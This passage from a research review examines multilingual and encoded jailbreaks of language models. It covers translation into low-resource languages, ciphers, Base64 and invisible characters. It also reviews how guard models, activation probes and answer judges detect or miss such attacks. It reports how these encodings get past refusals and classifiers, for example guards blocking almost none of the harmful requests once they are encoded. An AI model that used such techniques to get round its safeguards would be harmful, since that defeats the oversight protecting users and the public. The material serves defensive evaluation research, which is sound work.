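The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. The terms in the first inner bracket describe the model, and those in the second describe the difficulty of responding safely.

| Term | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | model | general tendency to respond safely |
| δ | model and language | how much safer the model is in this language than in English (negative if less safe) |
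| β | request | difficulty of the request in English |
| γ | language | difficulty the language adds to every request, for every model |
| τ | request and language | extra difficulty of this particular request in this language |
| α | request | how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition. An invented model with θ = 1 therefore has a σ(2 × 1), or 88%, chance of responding safely in English to a request with α = 2 and β = 0. In another language, the model might be slightly less safe (δ = −0.2) and the language might be harder for every model (γ = 0.3). If the request has no added difficulty of its own in that language (τ = 0), the chance is σ(2 × [0.8 − 0.3]) = σ(1), or 73%. If the request is especially difficult in that language (τ = 0.5), the chance is σ(0), or 50%.

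Harmful answers to the request rise from 12% in English to 50% in translation. The model's own weakness in the language (δ) accounts for 0.4 of the total drop of 2 inside σ, the language itself for 0.6, and the particular request (τ) for 1.0. A developer would respond to these differently. A large τ might lead them to check that one translation, whereas a strongly negative δ suggests that the model needs more safety training in that language.

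The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 0.5 to γ and subtracting 0.5 from the τ of every request in the language leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a prior that pulls most other τ values towards zero. In simulations, their way of choosing anchors worked well when translation made some requests harder and others easier, but it did worse than choosing anchors at random when translation made half of the requests harder and none easier. Their own estimates fall between these two cases, with 59% of the shifts upwards, but those estimates depend on the same anchors.

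The formula also gives each model a single general safety score, which makes sense only if models that handle one kind of harm well tend to handle the others well. Zhang and colleagues checked this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that could explain the pattern of responses. They had required the first factor to be at least 3 times as strong as the second. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail and 3.31 on XSafety, another multilingual dataset, and they call the XSafety result borderline.

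They interpret the result as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, in line with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. The statistics give only weak support for this interpretation. Safeguards against different harms can be correlated for many reasons besides a shared mechanism, just as students' grades in different subjects are. A single family of models with weak safeguards against every kind of harm would also produce a strong first factor. Grok was such a family, with up to 28.1% harmful answers, compared with at most 11.8% for any configuration in the other four families.

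The formula still predicted well when Zhang and colleagues left out all the data for one language, ranking a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. It can't estimate τ or γ for a language without data from that language, so this accuracy comes from information about the models and the difficulty of the requests in English. Evidently, much of what makes a response unsafe in a language such as Swahili also applies in other languages.

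### Models that are less safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, harmful answers were more common in English than in any of the other nine languages: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Across all Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were harmful in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was larger for Grok configurations that did not reason before answering (35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali) than for those that did (10.0% and 6.8%).

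English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of 61 configurations, well above the six or so expected by chance if all ten were equally safe. But the configurations are not independent, because most are the same model at a different sampling setting. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models, and four of the 16 were closely related versions of Grok.

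On XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the reversal. However, the group of 22 had changed, with eight fewer Grok configurations and eight from the GPT family that had not shown the pattern on MultiJail. The reversal therefore seems well supported, but whether a given model shows it depends partly on which requests are tested.

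*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports that an open-weight, 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 11.9% of requests in English, 5.1% in Albanian and 1.7% in Czech. Its rate in Chinese was slightly higher than in English, at 12.2%. Other models in the same test showed the usual pattern of more harmful answers in lower-resource languages. Olmo's rate, for example, was 4.1% in English and 17.6% in Albanian.

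A model might seem safer in Bengali because it can't read Bengali. To check for this in the Grok family, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to identify replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of replies across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, with the highest rate in Javanese (4.0%). Excluding these replies changed the rates of harmful replies by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English remained at least six points higher than in any of the three languages.

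The check rules out obvious confusion but not every misunderstanding, because its instructions counted any refusal of a harmful request as evidence that the model had understood. Maddula's point about one-line refusals applies here too. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of replies and found detailed compliance in English paired with short refusals in the low-resource language, but a model that refused after recognising one alarming word would produce the same pattern. Testing harmless requests in the same languages would show whether Grok is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Bengali or just refuses more.

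Some of the requests may not warrant a refusal. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless based on their wording, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. A model that answers such requests in English but refuses them in Bengali could look safer in Bengali while being less useful.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. They consider whether requests written by English speakers lose some of their force in translation, but point out that this should affect all the models, and English was the least safe language for only a minority of them. A developer's choices about helpfulness in English could matter more. Even without an explanation, the reversal means that evaluators shouldn't treat English as the safe baseline without measuring it.

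### Conditioning on a safe English answer

If a model answers a request harmfully in both English and Zulu, translation didn't cause the failure. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, therefore measured how often a model gave an unsafe answer in another language when its English answer had been safe:

bypass rate = P(unsafe in language L | safe in English)

Migone tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, far more languages than the other studies cover. The average bypass rate ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst. These figures are much higher than most of Zhang and colleagues' rates, but most of the nine translated languages in MultiJail have far more training text than a typical low-resource language.

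Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on which of three conditioning schemes Migone used to calculate the rates, though all three were meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses.

Comparing models by bypass rate can mislead when each model's rate covers only the requests it handled safely in English. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, model A handles 90 safely in English and gives unsafe answers to 27 of those in translation, a bypass rate of 30%. Model B handles only 60 safely in English, all of them among A's 90, and gives unsafe answers to 15 of those in translation, a rate of 25%, so B looks better. But if only 12 of A's unsafe answers were to the 60 requests both models handled safely in English, A's rate on those requests is 20%, while B's is still 25%. A's original rate was higher because it included 30 harder requests that B had already failed in English.

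Counting only requests that a model answered safely in English also leaves out those it answered unsafely in English but safely in translation. The model could therefore answer 25% of the counted requests unsafely in translation and still be less safe overall in English. Evaluators can show this by also reporting the share of requests answered safely in translation that the model answered unsafely in English.

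Chance can also raise the bypass rate. Suppose a model answers every request harmfully 20% of the time, whatever the language. Of the requests it handled safely in English, it will answer 20% harmfully in translation, so the bypass rate will be 20% even though translation had no effect. A second run in English provides the right comparison because it shows how many safe answers become unsafe when nothing has changed. Repeated runs are especially useful in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that the same model more often switched between safe and unsafe answers across attempts.

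Migone found the highest risk in a small group of language families, and the families ranked in a broadly similar order across models. An earlier version of the study, publicised by the data vendor Welo Data (2026), named the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families as the worst affected. The later paper is more cautious about the cause, because degenerate translations are concentrated in the same families and the similar ranking could reflect broken text as much as weak safety. The differences between models remained after all of Migone's controls.

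### Whether translation quality matters

Zhang and colleagues conclude that translation quality is a minor factor, since it explains about 1% of the variation in τ. In a very different study from the same month, Marx and Dunaiski call it the critical factor in whether attacks in low-resource languages succeed.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Marx and Dunaiski |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai, Vietnamese | Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa, Zulu |
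| Translators | native speakers, working for Deng and colleagues | Google Translate, then native speakers who also ran the conversations |
| Prompts | 315 single requests | 55 conversations of several messages |
| What quality is meant to explain | why some requests become harder than others in the same language | why success differs between languages, and between automated and human attempts |

Zhang and colleagues measured translation quality with four automated metrics. The average correlation between quality and τ was about −0.10, so quality accounted for about 1% of the variance in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

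The effect of quality could be larger than 1% for three reasons. If every Javanese translation were equally poor, the effect would be counted in γ, which applies to the whole language, and not in τ. MultiJail also contains few bad translations from which to measure an effect. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 as poor or unintelligible, another 66 as having noticeable problems, and the remaining 89% as good. Finally, the automated metrics agreed only weakly with the native speakers' ratings, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

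Severe translation errors did matter for individual requests. In the worst case, the Bengali version turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car up. Another translation used a Bengali word for "drugs" that meant medicine. Six of the 50 most extreme values of τ came from severe mistranslations, while Zhang and colleagues expected two by chance.

The hot-wiring question also distorts the paper's finding that τ is highest for physical harms, with theft at the top. Among the 100 highest τ values, 18 are for theft and average 4.0, but at least seven of those 18 come from this one question in different languages. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which the paper gives as an example of an abstract harm with low τ.

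An accurate translation can also change how a request comes across. Native speakers examined 30 accurate translations with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American Social Security number. *TukaBench* found that requests written for an African setting exposed more safety failures than direct translations of English ones. Literal translations of an American dataset may therefore understate the risk to local users, even when a native speaker would find no fault with the language. Part of the problem is that researchers rarely study other languages on their own. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a review of nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, found this pattern and a growing gap between English and other languages.

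Marx and Dunaiski started from conversations that had succeeded against models in English. They translated the messages with Google Translate and sent them in a fixed order. Native speakers then improved the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the replies.

| Language | Automated | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 points |
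| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 points |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 points |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 points |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 points |

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the gains in Xhosa and Zulu to better translation. But the human testers gained even more in English, where there was nothing to translate. All of the gain in Xhosa and Zulu, and most of it in Afrikaans, could therefore come from testers adapting to the model's replies. Skill clearly mattered, since the three Zulu speakers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%. Results for Swahili, the only language both studies cover, hardly changed, although only one person tested it.

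Marx and Dunaiski report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and success. Figures that high probably come from comparing language averages, and there were only four translated languages. Google Translate is better at Afrikaans than at Xhosa, but the models probably are too, so the correlation can't separate the effect of bad translations from that of poor comprehension. The quality scores can also miss errors, because they come from translating each message back into English and comparing it with the original. Google Translate could choose a wrong Xhosa word and then turn it back into the right English one.

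Marx and Dunaiski's explanation, that a bad translation makes an attack fail because the model can't follow it, is still plausible for Xhosa and Zulu, where the automated conversations produced more irrelevant and nonsensical replies. But it differs from Zhang and colleagues' result in direction as well as size. In MultiJail, the requests with poor translations had a higher average τ (0.58, against 0.13 for good ones), meaning they produced more answers scored as harmful. Deng and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction in 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 11.2% of machine-translated requests and 10.2% of human-translated ones.

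Both effects can occur because translations fail in different ways. If an error makes the text incoherent, the model misunderstands the request and the rate of harmful answers falls. If an error removes only the word that would have triggered a refusal, the model may answer, and a judge who knows the original request may score the answer as harmful. Over many requests, these effects partly cancel out, which would produce a weak correlation like the one Zhang and colleagues found.

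The length of the exchange could explain much of the remaining disagreement. If each translated message has a 95% chance of keeping its meaning, a scripted conversation of five messages has a 77% chance of keeping its meaning throughout. At 80% per message, that chance falls to 33%. A drop in translation quality that barely affects single requests can therefore derail a conversation in which each message depends on the one before.

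Neither study varied translation quality while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would use several translations of each request into one language, ranging from poor to excellent, written by people who do not also run the conversation. It would also count harmful answers, refusals and misunderstandings separately.

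## Filters that must read what the model can read

Developers often back up a model's refusals with a guard model, a separate classifier that screens its inputs or outputs. An input guard can block a request before it reaches the model. An output guard reads the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. If the model can read an encoded request but the guard can't, only the model's safety training is likely to prevent a harmful answer.

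Guards tend to be smaller than the models they protect because they have to check every message. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even the smaller guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Many guards also classify a text in a single pass, whereas the model may decode it step by step before answering. Wei and colleagues warn against this mismatch in their principle of safety-capability parity. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case.

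### Failing to read and failing to act

Guards can have the same detection and triggering failures as the models they protect. A guard that passes an encoded request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but failed to trigger a refusal, returning "safe" instead. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these failures in two open guards, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). They wrote 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics in 19 encodings. For each request, they recorded the guard's verdict and whether a probe trained on the guard's activations for plain text detected harm in the encoded version.

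The two guards blocked 98 and 99 of the 100 harmful requests in plain text, but neither blocked more than 2 in any of the 12 ciphers and encodings such as Base64. Much of this drop probably occurred because the guards could not read the requests. The general models that developers built them from could decode only 7 and 5 of the 19 encodings at all.

The probe was much harder to interpret. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings gave a usable probe reading as Zhang and colleagues added stricter checks.

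| Check added | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Allowance for the length of the requests | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with encodings the base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
| Testing on requests the probe had not seen | 3 | 4 |

With only the ordinary test, the researchers would have concluded that both guards understood most of the ciphers and let the requests through anyway. But the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so a probe could do well just by detecting length. A separate check removed one of WildGuard's last four encodings. The guard had blocked 25 of the 100 harmful requests in that encoding, but it also blocked 44 of the 100 harmless ones when they were written in plain text with a line claiming they were encoded.

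For the surviving encodings, the main result is how many harmful requests per 100 the guard represented as harmful but did not block. With invisible characters between the letters, this was 8 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. The probe counts a request as recognised if it scores above three-quarters of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so a quarter of harmless requests also count as recognised. WildGuard let 29 harmful requests through, of which chance would account for about 7, so its figure is weak evidence of a failure to act. Llama Guard let 17 through, of which chance would account for about 4, so its 8 is more convincing. For the ciphers, the probe gave no usable reading, so the guards could have failed either to recognise the harm or to act on it.

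### Detecting unusual text

A filter can also flag text that looks encoded without trying to read it. Zychlinski and Kainan use the fact that tokenizers split rare strings into short fragments:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

The filter tokenizes the text, calculates the average number of characters per token and flags anything below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. The passage from King's speech averages 4.8, so it passes. Shifting every letter three places lowers the average to 2.1, so the filter flags the encoded version. If a prompt mixes plain and encoded text, the filter can check a few tokens at a time instead of averaging over the whole prompt.

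Zychlinski and Kainan tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter classified 99.8% of the texts correctly. It separated plain prompts from encoded ones with 99.6% accuracy for four of the five encodings, which suggests that most errors were the same plain prompts, wrongly flagged each time. If so, the false alarm rate was about 0.8%, or 8,000 per million ordinary messages. Zychlinski and Kainan chose the threshold using the same prompts, so the filter may do worse on new text.

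The filter can flag short, ordinary sentences. "Is it ok if I go?" has 17 characters and seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, and its ratio of 2.4 characters per token is low enough to be flagged. Code is also likely to cause false alarms because it contains many brackets, operators and short variable names. An unfamiliar surname may split into several tokens, which matters most when the filter checks only five tokens at a time. None of the seven prompt collections used to test the filter was devoted to code or names.

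The filter also confused ordinary Chinese and Arabic with encoded text. To address this, Zychlinski and Kainan add the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which breaks a Chinese or Arabic character into pieces. Decoding those pieces separately produces more characters than the original text had, which shows that the text is in another script. This doesn't help with languages such as Zulu that use Latin letters. Any language that needs more than about 1.6 times as many tokens per character as the King passage would fall below the threshold, so ordinary writing in it would trigger the filter.

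The filter can also miss harmful requests, because a translation into a well-represented language, or a code that replaces words with other ordinary words, can have a normal ratio. It is therefore better suited to flagging messages for closer review than to blocking them.

### Decoding before classification

Another option is to give the guard a plain version of the request. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models that accept both text and images. The model first transcribes any text in an image and restates the encoded request in plain language, without answering it. The guard then classifies the restatement. If the restatement passes, the model answers the original request. Because the protected model decodes the request, the guard doesn't need to be able to read the encoding.

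The tests used five guards and eleven encodings, five in text and six in images. Transcription alone led text-only guards to block many more harmful image requests, because these guards cannot process images. The effect on harmless requests varied widely. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 9 points more of the harmless ones, while the increases for WildGuard were 84 and 69 points.

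The full results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models, show the downside of going further. An attack counts as successful here if any of the eleven encodings gets a harmful answer, so the success rates are much higher than for a single encoding.

| Defence | WildGuard: attack success / harmless refused | Llama Guard 3: attack success / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89% / 26% | 89% / 26% |
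| Guard alone | 77% / 48% | 66% / 29% |
| Decode, then guard | 68% / 62% | 78% / 33% |
| Guard checks text before and after decoding | 43% / 83% | 49% / 36% |

The 43% attack success rate was the lowest among the 30 combinations of guard, model and defence. The harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set designed to provoke needless refusals, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. But a guard that refuses 83% of such requests would be hard to use for medicine or security work. The process also needed 2.2 times as many calls to the model and took 1.9 times as long.

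Decoding requests first made Llama Guard 3 miss more harmful ones, mainly those disguised as code. It blocked 94% of these in their original form but only 21% after the model restated them as prose. Llama Guard seems to have been reacting partly to the format, since putting harmless requests in the same code raised its block rate from 10% to 61%. Restating a request can also lose some of its content. In the image tests, a transcript kept about 80% of the original request's content words, and a decoded version kept about 40%. When content is lost, the guard checks an incomplete paraphrase of the request that the model answers in full.

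Translating a request into English before screening it carries the same risk. *Blind, Not Weak* did not test other languages, but a translation in MultiJail turned hot-wiring a car into warming one up. If a guard's translator made that mistake, the guard would approve the harmless translation and the model would answer the harmful original.

### Training the guard on transformed examples

Developers can instead train the guard to recognise harm in more forms. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A language model generates harmful and harmless examples of each kind, and the researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples, apply known jailbreak methods, and combine these changes. They also train the input guard to block requests that set up a code for the reply, because an output guard given only the reply may be unable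 to interpret it.

The generalization test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, built from methods and transforms absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these by itself and 95% with the guards. All the attempts had worked on a model without safety training, so unintelligible requests don't explain the high block rate. Robustness generally improved as more transforms were added to the training data. Larger input guards also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar transforms, as the parity principle predicts.

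The 95% covers ciphers, translations and other jailbreak methods together, so detection could be weaker for any one of them. Sharma and colleagues also chose the blocking thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the figure is somewhat too high. Unfamiliar transforms also often made the model's answers worse, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that poor answers look more suspicious, which would have helped the output guard.

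An early prototype of the guards refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's consumer site. The later guards raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

A multilingual guard has to respond to the same intent in the same way, however it is worded. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that guards trained mostly on English cluster jailbreak prompts by language and separate harmful from harmless prompts especially poorly in low-resource languages. They translated English prompts into other languages and back, and kept only those that preserved their meaning and effect. They then trained a detector on 3,471 examples in 11 languages, using an objective that pulls jailbreak prompts together across languages and pushes them away from harmless ones.

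The detector scored an F1 of 98.5% and averaged 97.1% in languages missing from its training data. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, with recall, the share of jailbreaks it flags. But jailbreak prompts often have a recognisable style, and detecting that style in Swahili is easier than detecting a harmful request written as an ordinary question, so the result may not hold for the plain translated requests in MultiJail.

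Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested guards on MultiJail in *OMNIGUARD*. Llama Guard 3 flagged 67% of the requests, WildGuard 43%, and PolyGuard, a guard trained on many languages, 82%. The paper's own detector flagged 94%. MultiJail has no matching harmless requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. A perfect score may not be desirable, since some of the requests don't warrant a refusal.

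### Reading the main model's activations

OMNIGUARD, Verma and colleagues' detector, doesn't read the text at all. It uses the activations that the main model has already computed, so it benefits from the model's own understanding of the request. First, it looks for a layer where a sentence and its translation have similar activations:

U = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

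A high U means the layer represents meaning more than language. In Llama 3.3 70B, U peaked at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues trained a small classifier on that layer, using harmful and harmless examples in about half of their 73 languages and ciphers. Its accuracy averaged 86.2% in the 53 natural languages but 73.1% in the 20 ciphers, where U was also much lower.

The lower accuracy on ciphers matters only if the model can read them. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B using ordinary text, then applied it without retraining it to five character-level ciphers, before and after fine-tuning the model to use them.

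He et al. report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC used for probes above. It is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Before the model learned the ciphers, the AUROC was about 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning it reached 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text. They describe 98.85% once as the probe's maximum and once as a level it exceeded, so it isn't clear whether this is the best or worst result among the five ciphers.

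This result is encouraging for filters, because the probe failed when the model couldn't read the request and worked once it could. The remaining gap may still matter, since the probe ranked 1.15% of pairs wrongly on the ciphers, against about 0.1% on plain text. Small differences in AUROC can also correspond to large differences in how many harmful exchanges a filter catches. In another of He and colleagues' tests, raising the AUROC from 97.4% to about 98.2% increased the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 35.55%.

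Probes can raise false alarms when legitimate experts use the same terms as people with harmful intentions. He and colleagues reduced this by averaging the eight most suspicious stretches of text, so that a single word can't determine the result. Their probe still had trouble with long technical conversations. It also depends on the model forming a clear harm signal, which Ifebi and colleagues found to be weak in several low-resource languages. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

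### Combining the methods

Anthropic's more recent system combines a probe with a guard model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier guards had trouble with harmful requests split into harmless-looking pieces and with replies in code that made sense only alongside the request. More training examples can't fully solve the second problem for a guard that reads only the reply, so the researchers introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

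Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the earlier guards and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate per attempt was about half that of the earlier guards, but both vulnerability counts are small. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

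In the final version, a probe monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. If its score is high enough, a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. The probe can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. It would have sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the guard in December 2025, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier alone.

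The probe and the Haiku guard make different mistakes, which helps explain why they work better together. On about 7,000 past jailbreak attempts, the probe performed nearly as well as the guard, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging their scores caught more attacks than using either alone.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious vulnerability, but no method for extracting detailed answers to all eight target questions. Specialists outside the paid testing programme had found such methods against an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

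## Scoring the answers

After a transformed request gets past a model's refusals and any filters, a judge has to decide whether the reply is harmful. Most replies to plain English requests are clearly refusals or answers, but many replies to transformed requests are not clearly either. A reply may be in cipher or in a language the judge reads poorly. It may also be garbled, answer a different question, or contain only the decoded request.

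A rule that searches replies for "I'm sorry" will miss the same apology in ROT13, "V'z fbeel", and count the refusal as a success. If the transform is reversible, a program can decode the reply before anyone scores it. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic did this for AI agents in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). Decoding helps less when the model makes mistakes in the cipher, because the decoded text then has gaps.

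Length limits can also distort scores. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) capped replies to safety prompts at 768 tokens in English and 11 other languages. The limit cut off more of the non-English replies, and an answer that stops before its useful part may look safer than it is.

### Counting misunderstandings

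How an evaluation scores misunderstandings can determine whether translation seems to make a model safer or more dangerous. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help fulfil it. Each model first decided whether to open the page and then wrote an answer. When four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) opened the page, 64.3% of their answers were harmful in English and 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The share of failed answers, which were generic, confused or unusable, was 8.2% in English and 22.0% in the other four languages.

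| Treatment of failed answers | English | Four lower-resource languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 64.3% harmful | 52.7% harmful | −11.6 points |
| Missing | 70.0% harmful | 67.6% harmful | about −2.5 points |
| Successful attack | 72.5% "harmful" | 74.7% "harmful" | +2.2 points |
| Separate outcome | 64.3% harmful, 8.2% failed | 52.7% harmful, 22.0% failed | −11.6 and +13.8 points |

The two middle rows are approximate because they combine averages over four models. The last row is the most useful, since a reader can calculate the other three from it.

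Treating failed answers as missing assumes that they would have split between harmful and safe in the same proportions as the rest. Nawal and colleagues have some evidence for this. In a separate test, they asked the models to summarise each request's goal in English. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, the harmful rate for requests that the small models understood in translation was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in translation. For requests they didn't understand, the rate was 63.8% in English and 53.7% in translation. The apparent gain in safety therefore came mostly from requests that the models had misunderstood.

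Some answers are hard to classify as "failed", because a vague answer may be a deliberate way of withholding help. In another test, where the small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, an automated audit of 200 non-harmful answers classified 40.0% as refusals and 51.5% as failures or complaints about the language. The second figure drops to 34.5% without the vague answers. No human checked these labels. The problem is smaller in the larger open models and the commercial ones, where refusals made up more than half of the audited non-harmful answers in every language.

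Exclusions can also leave very little data. Llama 3.1 8B opened the page for about 208 of the 296 English requests, but only 60 of its answers received a score, because Nawal and colleagues excluded replies that had no final text or that the judge failed to score. The model's harmful rate of 63.3% in English is therefore based on fewer than a third of the cases in which it opened the page.

All the rates in the table also leave out requests for which the model never opened the page. The small models opened it 61.7% of the time in English and 92.1% of the time in the lower-resource languages. Harmful answers given after opening the page rose from 32.3% of all the requests that Nawal and colleagues could score in English to between 45% and 51% in the lower-resource languages. This rate per request matters more for misuse, and it rose even though the rate per opened page fell.

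### Scoring the quality of an answer

An answer can address a harmful request and still be useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a benchmark of 313 harmful prompts and a scoring method that accounts for this:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model grades the answer from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, and the method rescales both grades to between 0 and 1. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness gets 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a final score of 0.5. Any refusal scores 0.

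To check the method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies and used the median rating as the correct score. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of attack methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to put the less harmful methods higher. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85, and that of HarmBench, a classifier that other researchers released at about the same time, was 0.82.

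Souly et al. also tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong et al. reported for GPT-4 in Scottish Gaelic. They found the replies generally vacuous or incoherent. Yong et al. had printed the beginning of a reply that looked dangerous, but the full replies contained nothing anyone could act on. Souly et al. don't give a replacement figure. The two results are partly compatible because Yong et al. didn't grade replies for usefulness.

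An average StrongREJECT score is not an attack success rate, because models that behave very differently can have the same average. A model that gives perfect answers to a quarter of the requests and refuses the rest averages 0.25, and so does one that gives every request a vague answer graded 2 on both scales. The first model is much more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Evaluators should therefore report the distribution of scores, or at least the share above a stated threshold.

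Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks make models less capable, and tested this in two ways that removed the effect of refusals. They applied 37 attack methods to harmful prompts given to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and to 171 harmless general-knowledge questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

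The relationship between preventing refusals and lower answer quality could be partly an artefact of how the experiments measured refusals. They used the phrase search, so a cipher that made a model write nonsense counted as very good at preventing refusals while also lowering the quality of the answers. The experiments show that many transforms reduce quality, but they are weaker evidence that getting past a refusal itself reduces it.

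### Refusing an instruction and producing harmful text

A reply that only decodes the request gives the user nothing new, but a model can also decode text that is harmful in itself. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* therefore proposes measuring two kinds of safety. Instruction refusal is whether the model rejects a harmful instruction written in cipher. Generation safety is whether it avoids writing harmful text, even if the instruction is as innocent as "decode this".

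The paper measures both by comparing how well a model decodes harmless and harmful texts:

drop = decoding score on harmless texts − decoding score on harmful texts

For instruction refusal, the harmful texts are questions. A large drop in decoding accuracy from harmless to harmful texts counts as over-refusal, because writing out a question doesn't answer it. For generation safety, the harmful texts are answers, and a large drop is desirable. Across four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 71% of the harmless texts, 46% of the harmful questions and 51% of the harmful answers. GPT-4o decoded 48%, 42% and 47%, so it wrote out harmful answers almost as often as harmless texts.

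A drop in exact matches between harmless and harmful texts can reflect decoding errors as well as refusals. In the Caesar cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% for harmless texts to 64% for harmful questions. BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, fell by the same amount, from 1.00 to 0.65, as we would expect if Claude refused about a third of the questions and decoded the rest perfectly. In Atbash, exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but BLEU fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so most of the additional failures must have been nearly complete decodings with small errors. A scorer should label refusals directly instead of inferring them from failed matches.

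The distinction between decoding a request and answering it is still useful in ordinary attack tests. A judge given only the reply may mark a decoded harmful request as harmful because of the words it contains. If the judge also records whether the model answered the request, replies that only decode it can go in their own category.

### Capability loss

Researchers measure capability loss, or the "jailbreak tax", on questions with known answers:

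capability loss = 1 − (accuracy under the transform / accuracy on plain text)

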